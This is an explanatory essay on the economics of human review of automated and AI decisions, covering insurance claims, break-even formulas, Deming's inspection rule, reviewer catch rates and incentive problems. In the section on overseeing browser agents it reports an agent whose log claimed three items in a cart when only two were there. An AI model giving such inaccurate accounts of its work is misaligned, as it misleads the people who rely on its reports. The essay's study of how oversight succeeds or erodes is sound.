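# Competitive effects of human oversight costs on firms that automate production

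## What does it mean to keep a human in the loop, and what does it cost?

Human oversight of automation means having people check, approve or correct what a machine does. A bank may have a clerk confirm the loans that its software approves, and a warehouse may have a supervisor watch its robots and stop them when something goes wrong. These people cost money and slow the work down. A rival that uses the same machines without such staff saves money and time but has to deal with the mistakes they would have caught. Economists and managers therefore ask whether paying for oversight puts a firm at a competitive disadvantage.

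The European Data Protection Supervisor, which checks how EU institutions handle personal data, sets a fairly demanding standard for human oversight. Its *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) requires at least one person to monitor the system, evaluate its decisions and be able to intervene. American weapons policy distinguishes degrees of oversight. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024) separates weapons with a human "in the loop" from those with a human "on the loop", whose operators can monitor and halt an attack, and from those with a human "out of the loop", which select and engage targets without further intervention.

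Civilian usage is looser. EU guidelines from 2019, as the law firm Kramer Levin summarises them, define a human in the loop as the ability to intervene in every decision cycle, and many companies use the phrase for any human involvement. The narrow senses are more useful for counting costs. A human is in the loop when a machine's decision takes effect only after a person approves it, and on the loop when the machine acts by itself while a person watches and can step in. Under full automation, no person reviews or can stop individual decisions before they take effect.

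### One insurance claim, handled in different ways

Allianz's *When the storm clears, so should the claim queue* gives the example of Laura, a customer in Adelaide who loses A$250 worth of food in a 20-hour power cut. She files a claim online with Allianz, a German insurer. Seven AI agents (programs that carry out multi-step tasks on their own) check her cover, confirm that there was a storm, look for signs of fraud, calculate the payout and write a summary for a human claims handler. The handler reviews the claim less than five minutes after Laura files it. The handler is the human in the loop, because Allianz pays nothing until they agree.

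Allianz could instead let the software approve the claim and send the money at the end of the day, while a handler watched the list of approvals and held back any that looked wrong. That would put the human on the loop. One handler could cover many more claims because most would no longer need individual work. The protection would depend on the delay between approval and payment, because a handler who notices a bad payment after the money has gone can only try to recover it.

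Full automation removes the handler from the individual claim. Lemonade, an American insurer, deals with its customers mainly through chatbots. According to its *Form 10-K* for 2025, the company's annual filing to the US securities regulator, software handled roughly 55% of claims from start to finish at the end of that year, and Lemonade pays some of them in as little as two seconds, which leaves no time for a person to step in.

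Most firms mix the arrangements. Lemonade's software sends claims to human experts when it has no authority to settle them or when they raise concerns. Allianz's *For People. For Pets. For Trust* reports that 49.7% of the company's German pet insurance claims were fully automated in 2025, with uncertain cases going to staff. For the Australian food claims, the same page mentions experienced handlers only for potential rejections, although in Allianz's account of Laura's claim a person decides every payout. An insurer could have good reason to have people review only potential rejections, since wrongly refusing a claim hurts the customer more than wrongly paying it.

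A firm can also let the machine act and check a random sample of its decisions afterwards. Suppose an insurer's software settles 1,000 claims a week and gets 20 of them wrong, and a reviewer examines 50 claims picked at random. On average the sample will contain one of the 20 errors, and in about a third of weeks it will contain none. Over several months the insurer learns how often its software fails, but nearly all the customers whose claims were settled wrongly get no help. The EDPS also notes that the harm may already have happened when the reviewer looks, and that people outside the sample may never learn of the error. It recommends heavier sampling where the risk is high or the system's confidence is low. Since the decisions have already taken effect, sampling is best seen as an addition to full automation.

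### The parts of oversight cost

Wages are the most visible cost. If a reviewer costs the firm $40 an hour and spends three minutes on a claim, each review costs $2. Lemonade's *Shareholder Letter Q4 2025* puts the cost of handling one pet claim at $14 in 2025, down from $44 in 2021. Those figures cover all handling, not just review, so a $2 review would add about a seventh to the cost of a claim that software could otherwise handle for $14.

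The cost of delay is harder to estimate. Allianz's agents take minutes, but Laura's money arrives hours or a day later, and part of that wait is presumably the queue for a person. A few hours' delay costs an insurer little, but it could cost a lot in a business where prices change every second or where a production line stands idle until someone presses a button. Any output the firm loses while waiting is part of the cost of review.

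Staff hours also limit volume. A reviewer who needs three minutes per claim gets through 160 in an eight-hour day. If a storm brings in 1,600, the insurer needs ten reviewers or ten days, and storms are when food claims surge and Allianz's staff are busy with damaged houses. A firm under this pressure can hire, let the queue grow, or let its reviewers skim. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), a paper on the control of AI output, predicts the last of these, arguing that review becomes nominal once the volume of material persistently exceeds the reviewers' capacity. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) rates approval before action as the strongest and slowest form of control, and warns that it turns into rubber-stamping at high volume. Lemonade has added 1.2 million customers since the third quarter of 2022 while its headcount fell by 6%. A firm that has a person approve every claim cannot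 grow like that for long unless each review gets shorter.

The remaining cost is keeping reviewers vigilant. The EDPS notes that people become less vigilant when they watch a system that rarely fails, and the remedies it describes all add costs. One is training that includes examples of the system's failures. Another is having a second person check the first, which roughly doubles the wage bill. Airport security services use a third, projecting fictional weapons onto X-ray images at unpredictable moments to keep screeners alert and show them what they missed.

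Reviewers' skills can also erode over years. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, point out that researchers who hand their work to AI systems may lose the ground-level knowledge they need to spot errors in it. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, add that a firm that automates its entry-level jobs stops producing the experts who would later do the checking. Much of the cost of maintaining these skills is fixed, so a large firm that can spread a training programme over millions of reviews pays less per review than a small one.

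The total cost of human review depends on the number of reviews as well as the price of each, and a system's accuracy is a poor guide to how many reviews it will need. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), a study of errors in AI agents, cites a measurement of two systems whose accuracy without human help differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same 76% reliability target, one needed human review of 39.2% of its work and the other 29.6%. On 100,000 tasks at $2 a review, the difference would be $19,200.

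### The quantities behind the choice

A few symbols make it possible to compare firms and industries that otherwise have little in common. The figures in the examples are invented.

| Symbol | Meaning | Everyday example |
|---|---|---|
| h | Oversight cost: what one human review costs the firm in wages, delay and lost output | A shop manager spends three minutes approving a refund. At $40 an hour, h is $2, plus any sales lost while the queue waits. |
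| p | Error rate: the share of the machine's decisions that are wrong | Screening software rejects 10 of 100 job applicants, all of them qualified. For this group p is 10%. |
| d | Catch rate: the share of the machine's errors that a reviewer finds and corrects | A proofreader fixes eight of the ten mistakes in a machine translation. d is 80%. |
| f | Wrongful override: how often a reviewer changes a correct decision into a wrong one | A bank clerk blocks one in every hundred legitimate payments that the software had rightly let through. f is 1%. |
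| L | Loss per error: the total harm done by one uncorrected error, whoever suffers it | A wrong spare part costs a mechanic $150 in lost work and the seller $50 for a second delivery. L is $200. |
| s | Borne share: the fraction of that loss that falls on the firm itself | The seller of the spare part bears $50 of the $200. s is 25%. |

Even a small f can cancel much of the benefit of review. If an insurer processes 1,000 claims with p at 2%, d at 80% and f at 1%, the software makes 20 errors and the reviewer corrects 16 of them. The reviewer also spoils about ten of the 980 claims that the software had settled correctly. The insurer ends up with about 14 wrong decisions instead of 20, a reduction of about 30%, even though the reviewer catches 80% of the software's errors. With more accurate software and the same reviewer, review could add more errors than it removes.

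The firm's interest differs from everyone else's when it bears only part of the loss from an error, a share written as s. Lemonade lists among its business risks that its algorithms may overpay claims. The insurer bears the cost of an overpayment, except for any portion its reinsurers cover, so s is high. A wrongly refused claim mostly hurts the customer, and it affects the insurer only if the customer complains, sues or leaves. Economists call the part of the loss that falls on outsiders an externality, and a firm that looks only at its own accounts will not pay for reviews to prevent it. The break-even value of the error rate p, above which a review saves the firm more than it costs, depends on the other five quantities.

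### Three comparisons that people confuse

Evidence about automation often doesn't show what oversight costs, because research comparing human and machine work measures what happens when a machine replaces the worker. Automatic telephone switches, for instance, replaced the operators who had connected calls by hand. *Creative destruction* (2026) examines a recent case, an experimental market for games designed by either people or AI. Replacement saves the worker's entire wage. The fall in Lemonade's handling cost from $44 to $14 largely reflects this sort of replacement, so it doesn't show how much the company would save by dropping a check.

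Research that compares human-run markets with electronic ones is about where firms trade, so it provides little evidence about human oversight inside those firms. On a trading floor, people agree on prices face to face, while in an electronic market a computer matches the orders. But a bank can have a person approve every order it sends to an electronic market, and a floor broker can carry orders that a computer generated.

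The question is how machine work with human review competes against the same work without it. A firm that drops the review saves h on each decision but accepts the errors the reviewer would have caught. Much of the historical evidence instead concerns the replacement of workers or trading floors. That evidence can still show how quickly customers move when one way of working becomes cheaper, but it will tend to exaggerate the pressure to drop oversight, because a worker's whole wage is usually far more than the cost of a check.

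A large human staff does not prove that a firm has human oversight either. Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues (2026), in *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration*, model how far a firm should automate a task. Good accuracy is cheap but near-perfect accuracy is disproportionately expensive, so the cheapest choice is often to automate part of the work and leave the rest to people. Those people do what the machine cannot, and the firm may have no one reviewing its automated decisions.

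### A burden or a source of quality

One view is that oversight puts a firm at a competitive disadvantage. The reviewed firm pays h repeatedly, and its rival can use the saving to lower prices or speed up service. Catalini and colleagues support this view with a model in which the cost of automating a task falls steeply as computing power and knowledge accumulate, while the cost of verifying the result stays tied to human time. In the model, deploying unverified systems therefore becomes rational for the individual firm. Andrew Critch, an AI researcher, has extended the idea to an entire economy of automated companies. Customers may also dislike human review. In a choice experiment in *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market* (2026), users of AI assistants valued freedom from human review of their conversations at $11.20 a month, and at $15.24 for highly sensitive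 tasks. They objected to a stranger reading their messages, a concern that hardly applies to a check on a food claim.

The opposing view is that oversight improves quality and customers pay for it. Catalini and colleagues themselves expect verification to become a company's most defensible production technology, because buyers will value trusted results once raw output is cheap. Some survey evidence supports this view. KPMG UK (2026) polled 2,000 British adults and found that 66% of those aged 18 to 24 would pay more for insurance that guaranteed greater human involvement in claims, compared with 31% of the over-65s. Only 36% of all respondents would accept a fully automated process in return for lower premiums. *AI Consumer Research*, based on a survey of 5,026 consumers for Britain's financial regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), found that consumers were less willing to use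 AI when it had more autonomy.

The most careful of these studies, *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?* (Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt, 2026), had 1,919 American job seekers choose repeatedly between two screening systems with randomly varied features. Human involvement made them 27 percentage points more likely to choose a system, and a cut in wrongful rejections from 30% to 10% made them 28.5 points more likely. The gap between these two effects was too small to distinguish from chance. But employers buy the screening systems, and they gain from meeting applicants' preferences only if good candidates would otherwise go elsewhere.

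All of these people were saying what they would do. *Creative destruction* measured how much people would pay for actual games and found that buyers preferred the AI's designs, and that telling them who had designed a game made no significant difference. Those games had no human reviewer and a bad one did little harm, so the result may not carry over to insurance or medicine. Still, it is a reason for caution about a premium that appears only in surveys. Familiarity with AI may also reduce the premium. Claims Magazine (2026) reports a survey in which 59.5% of daily AI users were comfortable with AI deciding insurance claims, compared with 27% of British consumers overall. But daily users may have trusted the technology more to begin with, in which case the gap does not predict what everyone else will come to accept.

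## When does a human check pay for itself?

A review pays for itself when it saves the firm more than it costs. The chance that a machine's decision is wrong and that the reviewer corrects it is p·d. Each correction saves the firm s·L, so a review saves p·d·s·L on average.

Against this the firm must set h and the damage from wrongful overrides, which have a chance of (1 − p)·f and cost the firm an amount F each. Review therefore pays when

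p·d·s·L > h + (1 − p)·f·F

Moving every term that contains p to the left and dividing gives the break-even error rate:

break-even p = (h + f·F) / (d·s·L + f·F)

Suppose a review costs $2, the reviewer catches 60% of errors and never spoils a correct decision, and each error does $500 of harm, all of which falls on the firm. Reviewing a wrong decision then saves $300 on average, so reviews break even when one decision in 150, or 0.67%, is wrong. If the firm's software is wrong 2% of the time, each $2 review saves an average of $6. If it is wrong 0.3% of the time, each review saves an average of 90 cents, and the firm loses $1.10.

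If the reviewer also overturns 1% of correct decisions, at a cost to the firm of $50 each, the break-even error rate rises to 0.83%. The increase is small because wrongful overrides are cheap in this example. If each one cost $500, as much as the error that review is meant to prevent, the break-even rate would be 2.3%.

The catch rate, d, matters as much as the price of a review, h. With no wrongful overrides, halving d to 30% doubles the break-even error rate to 1.33%, as doubling h would. The example assumes a 60% catch rate, but a firm cannot count on that rate holding, because reviewers can become less vigilant. Costlier errors lower the break-even rate. If an error costs $50,000, a $2 review with a 60% catch rate pays for itself even when the software is wrong only once in 15,000 decisions.

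### The firm's interest and everyone's interest

If the reviewer again makes no wrongful overrides but the firm bears only a quarter of the $500 loss, each caught error saves the firm $125, and its break-even error rate rises to 2.67%. The total loss from an error is still $500, so when everyone's losses are counted, review is worth its cost at any error rate above 0.67%. Between these two rates, the firm saves money by dropping the check, even though the check prevents losses greater than its cost.

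At an error rate of 1.5%, the average costs per decision look like this:

| | With review | Without review |
|---|---|---|
| Firm's cost if it bears the whole loss | $5.00 | $7.50 |
| Firm's cost if it bears a quarter of the loss | $2.75 | $1.88 |
| Cost to others if the firm bears a quarter | $2.25 | $5.63 |

A firm that bears the whole loss from errors gains $2.50 per decision from review, so a rival that drops the check saves on wages but ends up with higher total costs. If firms bear only a quarter of the loss, the rival comes out 87 cents ahead per decision and other people lose $3.38. With the same reviewer, software and error, oversight can therefore be an advantage or a handicap, depending on the share of the loss that firms bear, s. Liability rules can affect competition by changing s.

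### Deming's rule: inspect everything or nothing

Factories faced this choice long before they used AI. The statistician W. Edwards Deming gave a rule for it in *Out of the Crisis*. As SPC for Excel's *Inspecting Supplier Material* (2005) explains, a factory compares the cost of inspecting one incoming part, k1, with the cost of taking apart and repairing a finished product that contains a bad one, k2. It should inspect every part if the share of defective parts is above k1/k2, and none if the share is below that. This rule gives the break-even point when the inspector makes no mistakes and the firm bears the whole loss.

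In one of Deming's examples, a television maker paid 30 cents to test each integrated circuit. Repairing a set with a bad circuit cost $30, so the break-even defect rate was 1%. Only 0.015% of the circuits were defective, yet the company tested all of them. This wasted almost 30 cents per circuit, or nearly $18 per 60-circuit television. In another, a department store could check a transaction for 25 cents, while a mistake cost $500 to correct later. The break-even rate was 0.05% and the actual rate was 0.1%, so the store should have checked every transaction.

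The rule calls for inspecting either every part or none because it treats all parts as equally likely to be bad, so if inspecting one is worth the money, inspecting the next is too. This holds only while the supplier's process is in statistical control, meaning that the defect rate varies by chance around a stable average. SPC for Excel therefore advises factories that have stopped routine inspection to keep inspecting enough parts to confirm that the process is still in control. Baudin (2017) describes a similar practice, in which factories accept parts from trusted suppliers without inspection and check every unit from new or distrusted ones until quality improves. A firm that uses AI could treat a new version of its software like a new supplier, because the old version's error rate may no longer apply.

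Deming also assumed that the factory tests every finished product before it leaves, so the factory finds the bad parts and pays for them. A wrongly refused insurance claim gets no such test, so applying k1/k2 to it without adjusting for the share of the loss the insurer bears would overstate the insurer's incentive to check.

### Checking only the riskiest cases

Decisions often differ in ways that a firm can see in advance. Suppose an insurer has 1,000 claims, of which 900 are routine, with an error rate of 0.2%, and 100 are unusual, with an error rate of 8%. The average is 0.98%, above the break-even rate of 0.67%, so an insurer that must choose between all and none should review all. With the original figures ($2 a review, a 60% catch rate and a $500 loss that the insurer bears in full), the expected costs are:

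| Policy | Cost of reviews | Cost of remaining errors | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review nothing | $0 | $4,900 | $4,900 |
| Review everything | $2,000 | $1,960 | $3,960 |
| Review the 100 unusual claims | $200 | $2,500 | $2,700 |

Reviewing the routine claims costs $1,800 and prevents only about one error, worth $540. The insurer should compare each claim's error rate, not the average, with the break-even rate. It should also consider the size of the claim, since a routine $50,000 claim may be worth checking even if a doubtful $20 claim is not. The gain from selective review depends on telling risky claims from safe ones. If the insurer's risk scores were no better than chance, the 100 claims it picked would contain about one error instead of eight, and the advantage over reviewing everything would disappear.

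An AI agent that works through many steps needs a rule for deciding which of them go to a person. Pal and Bhattacharya (2026), in *The Stochastic Gap*, propose one based on a company's records of past work. The agent passes a step to a person if the records contain too few similar situations, if the usual next step is unclear, or if a lot of money is at stake. Otherwise it acts alone. The expected cost of a case is

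(automated cost per step × all steps) + (extra cost of a person × steps passed to a person)

A fuller cost model adds a penalty for each mistake in an automated step. Suppose a purchase takes six steps, and each costs 10 cents if automated or $2 if a person handles it. If a person handles two of the steps, processing the purchase costs $4.40. Having a person handle only one cuts this to $2.50, but that saves money overall only if the newly automated step adds less than $1.90 in expected penalties.

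Pal and Bhattacharya tested the rule on the records of 251,734 purchasing cases at a multinational company. Their simulated agent learned from the earlier 80% of cases and chose the most common next step in the rest. Under a strict rule, people handled 3.02 steps per case and 55.6% of cases finished without a mistake. A looser rule reduced these figures to 1.90 steps and 45.2%. If each human step costs an extra $2, the looser rule saves $2.24 per case, but about ten fewer cases in every hundred finish without a mistake. It therefore saves money overall only if each additional failed case costs the company less than about $22.

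The success rates are a poor guide to what current AI agents can do, because the simulated agent only copied past habits. The test also counted every departure from what employees had done as a mistake, and every step passed to a person as correct. More generally, review of some steps can hold up most cases. Under the strict rule, the agent could handle 53.3% of the steps in the full records on its own, but could complete only 7.1% of cases that way. A moderately looser rule raised these shares to 72.2% and 49.6%, largely because it let the agent handle a few common steps, such as recording an invoice. Where waiting is expensive, a firm may gain more from making one of these common steps reliable than from automating several rare ones.

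### The best level of automation

Srivastava and Sah (2026), in *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems*, measure automation on a scale from 0 to 1. They calculate the expected loss from a decision by multiplying the chance that the system fails, the chance that a failure causes harm at that level of automation, and the average severity of the harm. If p is the chance of failure, d the chance that a reviewer catches it, and L the average severity, the expected loss is p × L without review and p × (1 − d) × L with it, because only the errors that the reviewer misses do harm. Total cost is the expected loss plus the cost of running and overseeing the system. It is lowest at the level where a little more automation would save as much in running and oversight costs as it would add in expected losses. That level shifts towards human control when errors become more frequent or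 more severe, or when oversight becomes cheaper.

Partial automation can be cheapest because Srivastava and Sah assume that harm rises at an increasing rate as automation increases. This happens when a firm gives its riskiest cases to people, since each further case it automates is riskier than the last. If all cases are alike, the total cost changes at a constant rate, so the cheapest choice is full automation or none, as in Deming's rule. The total includes the whole loss, whoever suffers it, so a firm that bears only part of the loss will automate more.

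Money spent on oversight could instead go to better software. Srivastava and Sah show that a firm should divide its budget so that the last dollar spent on each prevents the same amount of loss. They apply their formula to Knight Capital, an American trading firm that lost $440 million in 45 minutes in 2012 after a faulty software update. They estimate that closer oversight would have reduced the expected loss to about $74 million, and better testing to $45 million. Both estimates rest on assumed probabilities, so they illustrate the method but do not establish which remedy would have worked better.

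The cost of better software to a firm depends on how many other firms share it. When a system serves a single firm, Li and colleagues estimate that automation is worthwhile for only about 11% of the pay that goes to tasks exposed to computer vision. The share is much larger when many firms use the same system, because a supplier can spread the development cost over all of them and afford higher accuracy. Error rates could then fall for all its customers at once, and human review would no longer be worth its cost for some of them.

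### How review shrinks the savings from AI

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), an OpenAI study of office work, compared AI models with experienced professionals on 220 tasks from 44 occupations. A professional needed 404 minutes per task on average, worth $361 at median wages. GPT-5, then one of OpenAI's newest models, was 90 times faster and 474 times cheaper. However, an expert needed another 109 minutes, worth $86, to assess the result, and GPT-5's work met the standard in only 39% of cases.

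The calculation assumes that an expert reviews GPT-5's work and redoes the whole task if the work falls short. The average cost is then about $307 per task, made up of 76 cents for the model, $86 for the review and $220 for redoing 61% of the tasks. An unaided professional costs 1.18 times as much and takes 1.12 times as long. If the expert can keep asking the model for new attempts, these ratios rise to 1.63 and 1.39.

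The condition has the same form as Deming's. Trying the model first saves money only if its success rate exceeds the ratio of the review cost to the task cost, about 24% here. GPT-4o, an older model, succeeded 12.5% of the time, so using it with review cost more than not using it.

The $86 may overstate the cost of an ordinary check, because the graders compared several pieces of work and wrote down their reasons. Patwardhan and colleagues also leave out the review that human work often receives. On the other hand, they do not count the cost of catastrophic mistakes, which a reviewer might prevent.

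These ratios compare AI and a reviewer with a person working alone. If a firm's rival uses the same AI without review, the firm pays $307 per task while the rival pays 76 cents but also delivers the bad work. When other experts looked at tasks that GPT-5 had lost, they rated about 29% of its results as unfit for use, including about 3% that would have been catastrophic. If all the remaining 61% of tasks were losses, roughly 18% of its total output would be unfit. The simple break-even condition leaves out the cost of redoing this work. Even if a reviewer caught every unfit result and sent only those back, review would pay only if each one would otherwise cost the firm more than about $840, which is $361 to redo the task plus $478 for the reviews needed to find it.

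Newer models succeed much more often. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.2* reports that GPT-5.2 matched or beat professionals in 70.9% of comparisons at less than 1% of their cost. That cost cannot include review, because an $86 review alone is 24% of the professional's cost. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5* reports a score of 84.9% for GPT-5.5. If reviews still cost $86 and experts redo the remaining 15.1% of tasks, the average cost falls to about $141, while a professional alone costs about 2.6 times as much.

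Review would then make up about 61% of the cost, compared with 28% for GPT-5. Even a model that never failed would be only 4.2 times cheaper than the professional if someone spent $86 checking each result. Better AI therefore makes review a larger share of a careful firm's costs and leaves fewer errors for the reviewer to find. Both changes make firms more tempted to drop review, unless reviews become faster too.

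### The cost to automate and the cost to verify

Catalini and colleagues build a theory of the whole economy on this difference. In their model, the cost of automating a task equals its difficulty divided by the available computing power and knowledge. The cost of verifying the result is

reviewer's wage × time until the outcome is known ÷ reviewer's experience

A programmer can see some coding errors in milliseconds, while a venture capitalist may wait years to learn whether an investment was sound. An experienced reviewer can often foresee the outcome but costs more to hire. If a reviewer with twice the experience earns more than twice the wage, hiring that reviewer makes each check more expensive.

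A firm automates a task when that costs less than paying a worker. It can afford to verify the result when the check costs less than a limit that Catalini and colleagues call the verification budget. The two tests sort tasks into four zones:

| | Affordable to verify | Too expensive to verify |
|---|---|---|
| **Cheap to automate** | Safe Industrial Zone | Runaway Risk Zone |
| **Expensive to automate** | Human Artisan Zone | Pure Tacit Zone |

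More computing power moves tasks into the top row, and the loss of experienced staff moves them into the right-hand column. Catalini and colleagues therefore expect the Runaway Risk Zone to grow, although they assumed their cost curves rather than measuring them.

The verification budget plays the same role as p·d·s·L, the most a review can be worth to the firm. In the earlier example with an error rate of 1.5%, a review is worth $4.50 to a firm that bears the whole loss and $1.13 to one that bears a quarter, so a $2 check pays for itself only at the first firm. A task can therefore move into the Runaway Risk Zone without any change in the technology, simply because the firm can leave more of the loss to others.

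The zones do not depend on how often the machine is wrong. Software that almost never fails at a task falls in the Runaway Risk Zone if checking is expensive, even though skipping the check may be the right choice for everyone. Catalini and colleagues model the danger separately, by assuming that harm grows with the amount of unverified work and with the gap between what AI agents do and what people want.

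Slow feedback makes it harder to tell which tasks are safe to leave unchecked. A firm must know p to use the break-even condition, and it learns p by finding out which decisions were wrong. A lender that makes ten-year loans may have to decide how much review to pay for long before it knows how often its software was wrong.

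## Do human reviewers catch the errors, and what keeps them attentive?

The break-even condition takes the catch rate d and the wrongful override rate f as given. Both depend on how reviewers behave, and most measured catch rates are well below the 60% assumed so far.

### How many errors reviewers find

Peer review at scientific journals provides a baseline for how well reviewers catch errors in human work. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026), a review of research by AI agents, describes trials that counted how many known errors peer reviewers found in a manuscript. In one trial, 203 reviewers caught roughly a third of the ten major errors, and 68% of them missed that the conclusions did not follow from the results. In another, 522 reviewers found an average of 2.6 of nine major errors, or 29%. Short training packages improved detection only modestly.

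*EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026) reports a similar test on AI output. Twelve experts scored 12 teaching videos on ten criteria, first alone and then with an AI system's scores in front of them. The researchers had replaced some of the AI's scores with wrong ones, at least two points off on a five-point scale. They told the experts to verify the AI's scores but did not mention the planted errors. On average, the experts caught 44% of the 26 planted errors and wrongly flagged 10% of the 80 correct scores.

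If the experts had overturned everything they doubted, they would have overturned 44% of the AI's errors (d) and 10% of its correct decisions (f). If the AI's error rate is p, review removes p·d errors per decision and adds (1 − p)·f, so it reduces errors only if p is above f/(d + f), which is 18.5% here. The test was also fairly easy, because Dong and colleagues kept only errors that a viewer could verify from the video itself.

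*Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (2026) reports lower catch rates from real laboratory work. In three experiments, a person supervising a team of AI agents that ran X-ray measurements detected 12%, 12% and 26% of the agents' errors. These shares probably understate what the person would have caught alone, because the agents found many of their own errors. The person helped by noticing physically odd results, such as measurement positions that stayed on a 0.05 mm grid although the settings allowed steps of 0.01 mm.

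People also struggle to check agents that use a web browser. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, watched 12 employees of a large technology firm work with such an agent. The participants could edit its plan and take over the browser, yet 16 of the 31 attempts that ran to completion ended with a wrong result. One participant believed an entry in the agent's log that it had put three items in a shopping cart, although the cart held only two. In a later study, also with 12 people, a redesigned display helped participants find errors faster but did not meaningfully improve their accuracy. Among participants who missed an error, those using the new display were more confident that the agent was right than those using the old one.

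Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, can make people less accurate than they would be working alone. Mollick, a Wharton professor who helped run an experiment with an earlier generation of AI, reports that management consultants solved a deliberately misleading problem 84% of the time without AI and only 60 to 70% of the time with it.

Programmers report being more careful with AI-written code. Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Plausible Is Not Enough*, surveyed 239 code reviewers, and 61.1% said they required more evidence before approving an AI-written change than a human-written one. If doubts remained, 43.9% would block an AI-written change and 19.4% would block a human-written one. But Rahman and colleagues also describe an experiment by Singh and colleagues in which 385 developers accepted or rejected code revisions labelled as human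 or AI work. The label had no statistically detectable effect. Developers accepted more of the incorrect revisions when the code was complex.

Records of actual projects are less informative about d, because nobody knows how many of the changes were faulty. *On the Use of Agentic Coding* (2025) found that projects accepted 83.8% of agent-written changes and 91.0% of human-written ones, and that most rejections were due to the project's circumstances, such as another developer having already made the change. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) examined later repairs at one company. Programmers opened a bug fix within a week of an AI-written change 5.3 percentage points more often than after other changes, but they also opened new feature work 4.8 points more often. They seem to have been busier in general, which is weak evidence that reviewers were not letting through unusually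 bad code.

Some changes get no human review, so d is zero for them. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public code from AI developers and other organisations with AI projects. It found that people typically reviewed a smaller share of AI-written changes than of others, with a median gap of 8.1 percentage points. The gap disappeared after weighting by contributor, so a few prolific users of AI may account for it. For developers who ran fleets of agents, the review rate fell below 30%.

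### Overruling correct decisions

People also reject good advice. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to each judge 44 job applications on the applicants' mathematical ability, which an international test had already measured. Some recruiters worked alone. Others received recommendations from software with an accuracy of about 75%, about 85% or 100%, and they knew how accurate their software was.

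Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, calculates from Dell'Acqua's regressions that the recruiters were right 72.3% of the time alone, 75.4% with software that was 75% accurate, and 74.4% with software that was 85% accurate. Recruiters using the more accurate software were therefore right about 11 percentage points less often than the software alone. Even if they caught none of its errors, they must have overturned about 12% of its correct recommendations. If they caught half of its errors, they overturned about 21%.

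Radiologists have shown a similar weakness. In Wharton's *Why Adding a Human Doesn't Automatically Make AI Better*, Purdue University economist Alex Moehring describes a study of hundreds of radiologists that he conducted with Nikhil Agarwal and others. Those with AI predictions did about as well on average as those without, although the AI alone outperformed roughly three-quarters of the radiologists. They gave the AI's predictions too little weight. They also counted some evidence twice, because they didn't account for how often they and the AI were looking at the same information.

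Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) found the same under-reaction among people who judged whether statements were true, in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*. When the AI was confident, people who saw its prediction were right less often than the AI. They trusted the AI about as much as its accuracy warranted, but they were overconfident in their own judgment, which was the main cause of the under-reaction.

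A meta-analysis of 106 experiments by Vaccaro and colleagues (2024), which Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues cite, similarly found that people and AI together did worse on average than the better of the two alone. The experiments predate current AI agents, and a combination that does worse than the better of the two can still do better than an unaided person. But a firm deciding whether to drop its reviewers already has the software, so it needs to know whether the reviewers improve on the software alone.

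### Why attention falls as software improves

Dell'Acqua was mainly interested in effort. Recruiters with the 75% software spent more time on each application and opened more of its sections than those with the 85% software. Dell'Acqua concluded that people pay less attention when the software is good. The evidence that this made recruiters less accurate is weaker. The difference in accuracy was statistically significant only on a scale that combined their decisions with their confidence in them. Collins doubts that this difference would replicate, but is more optimistic about the results on time and effort.

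*Flow-by-Flow* notes that human inspectors miss rare targets disproportionately often, so even reviewers who try hard can catch a smaller share of errors as the error rate falls. Checking less can also be sensible when errors are rare. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) models a worker who decides how long to check a draft, with each further minute less likely to reveal an error. Suppose an error takes five minutes to find on average, ten to repair and 600 to sort out later if the worker misses it. A worker who wants to minimise the total time should not check at all if fewer than 0.85% of drafts are wrong. Above that rate, the worker should check just long enough for 0.85% of drafts to go out with an error. The worker then catches 83% of errors if the software gets 5% of drafts wrong, 58% at 2% and 15% at 1%.

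In this model, better software saves time but does not improve the finished work until its error rate falls below 0.85%. If a worker believes the software is ten times as reliable as it is, they finish sooner and let through up to ten times as many errors.

Lijo's worker takes the 600 minutes into account, but an employee may not, because the employer bears that cost. Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton School argue that it becomes harder to motivate such an employee as the software improves, a problem they call the human-AI contracting paradox. Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, prove a general version. In the simplest case, the firm cannot see whether the reviewer checked, so it pays a bonus B only if the final output is right. Checking costs the reviewer effort worth e. Without a check, the output is right with probability 1 − p, and with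 one the probability is 1 − p + p·d. Checking raises the reviewer's expected bonus by p·d·B, so it is worth the effort only if

B ≥ e / (p·d)

If e is $2 and d is 60%, the bonus must be at least $67 when the software is wrong 5% of the time and $667 when it is wrong 0.5% of the time. The firm pays this bonus on almost every decision, because the output is nearly always right whether or not anyone checks it. The check is worth paying for only if an uncaught error would cost the firm more than about $2,200 at the 5% error rate, or about $222,000 at 0.5%. Cutting the error rate to a tenth raises this threshold about a hundredfold, because the bonus is ten times as large and the check prevents a tenth as many errors.

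The paradox arises only if the firm cannot take money from the reviewer. A $667 fine for each wrong output would motivate the reviewer just as well, and a diligent reviewer would pay only $1.33 per decision on average. But someone who earns a few dollars per review can hardly risk such a fine. The threat of dismissal works similarly if the job pays better than the alternatives.

In *Toward a Bad Job Economy*, Fahn, Li and Sun (2026) show that firms may respond by giving up on careful work. They assume that AI makes passable work much easier and careful work only slightly easier, so a firm that wants careful work has to pay more for it. The firm may then prefer low-paid jobs that demand little effort, even when careful work would create more total value. Wharton's summary of Bastani and Cachon's research lists other possible responses, including delaying the use of advanced AI and relying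 on it entirely while accepting occasional failures.

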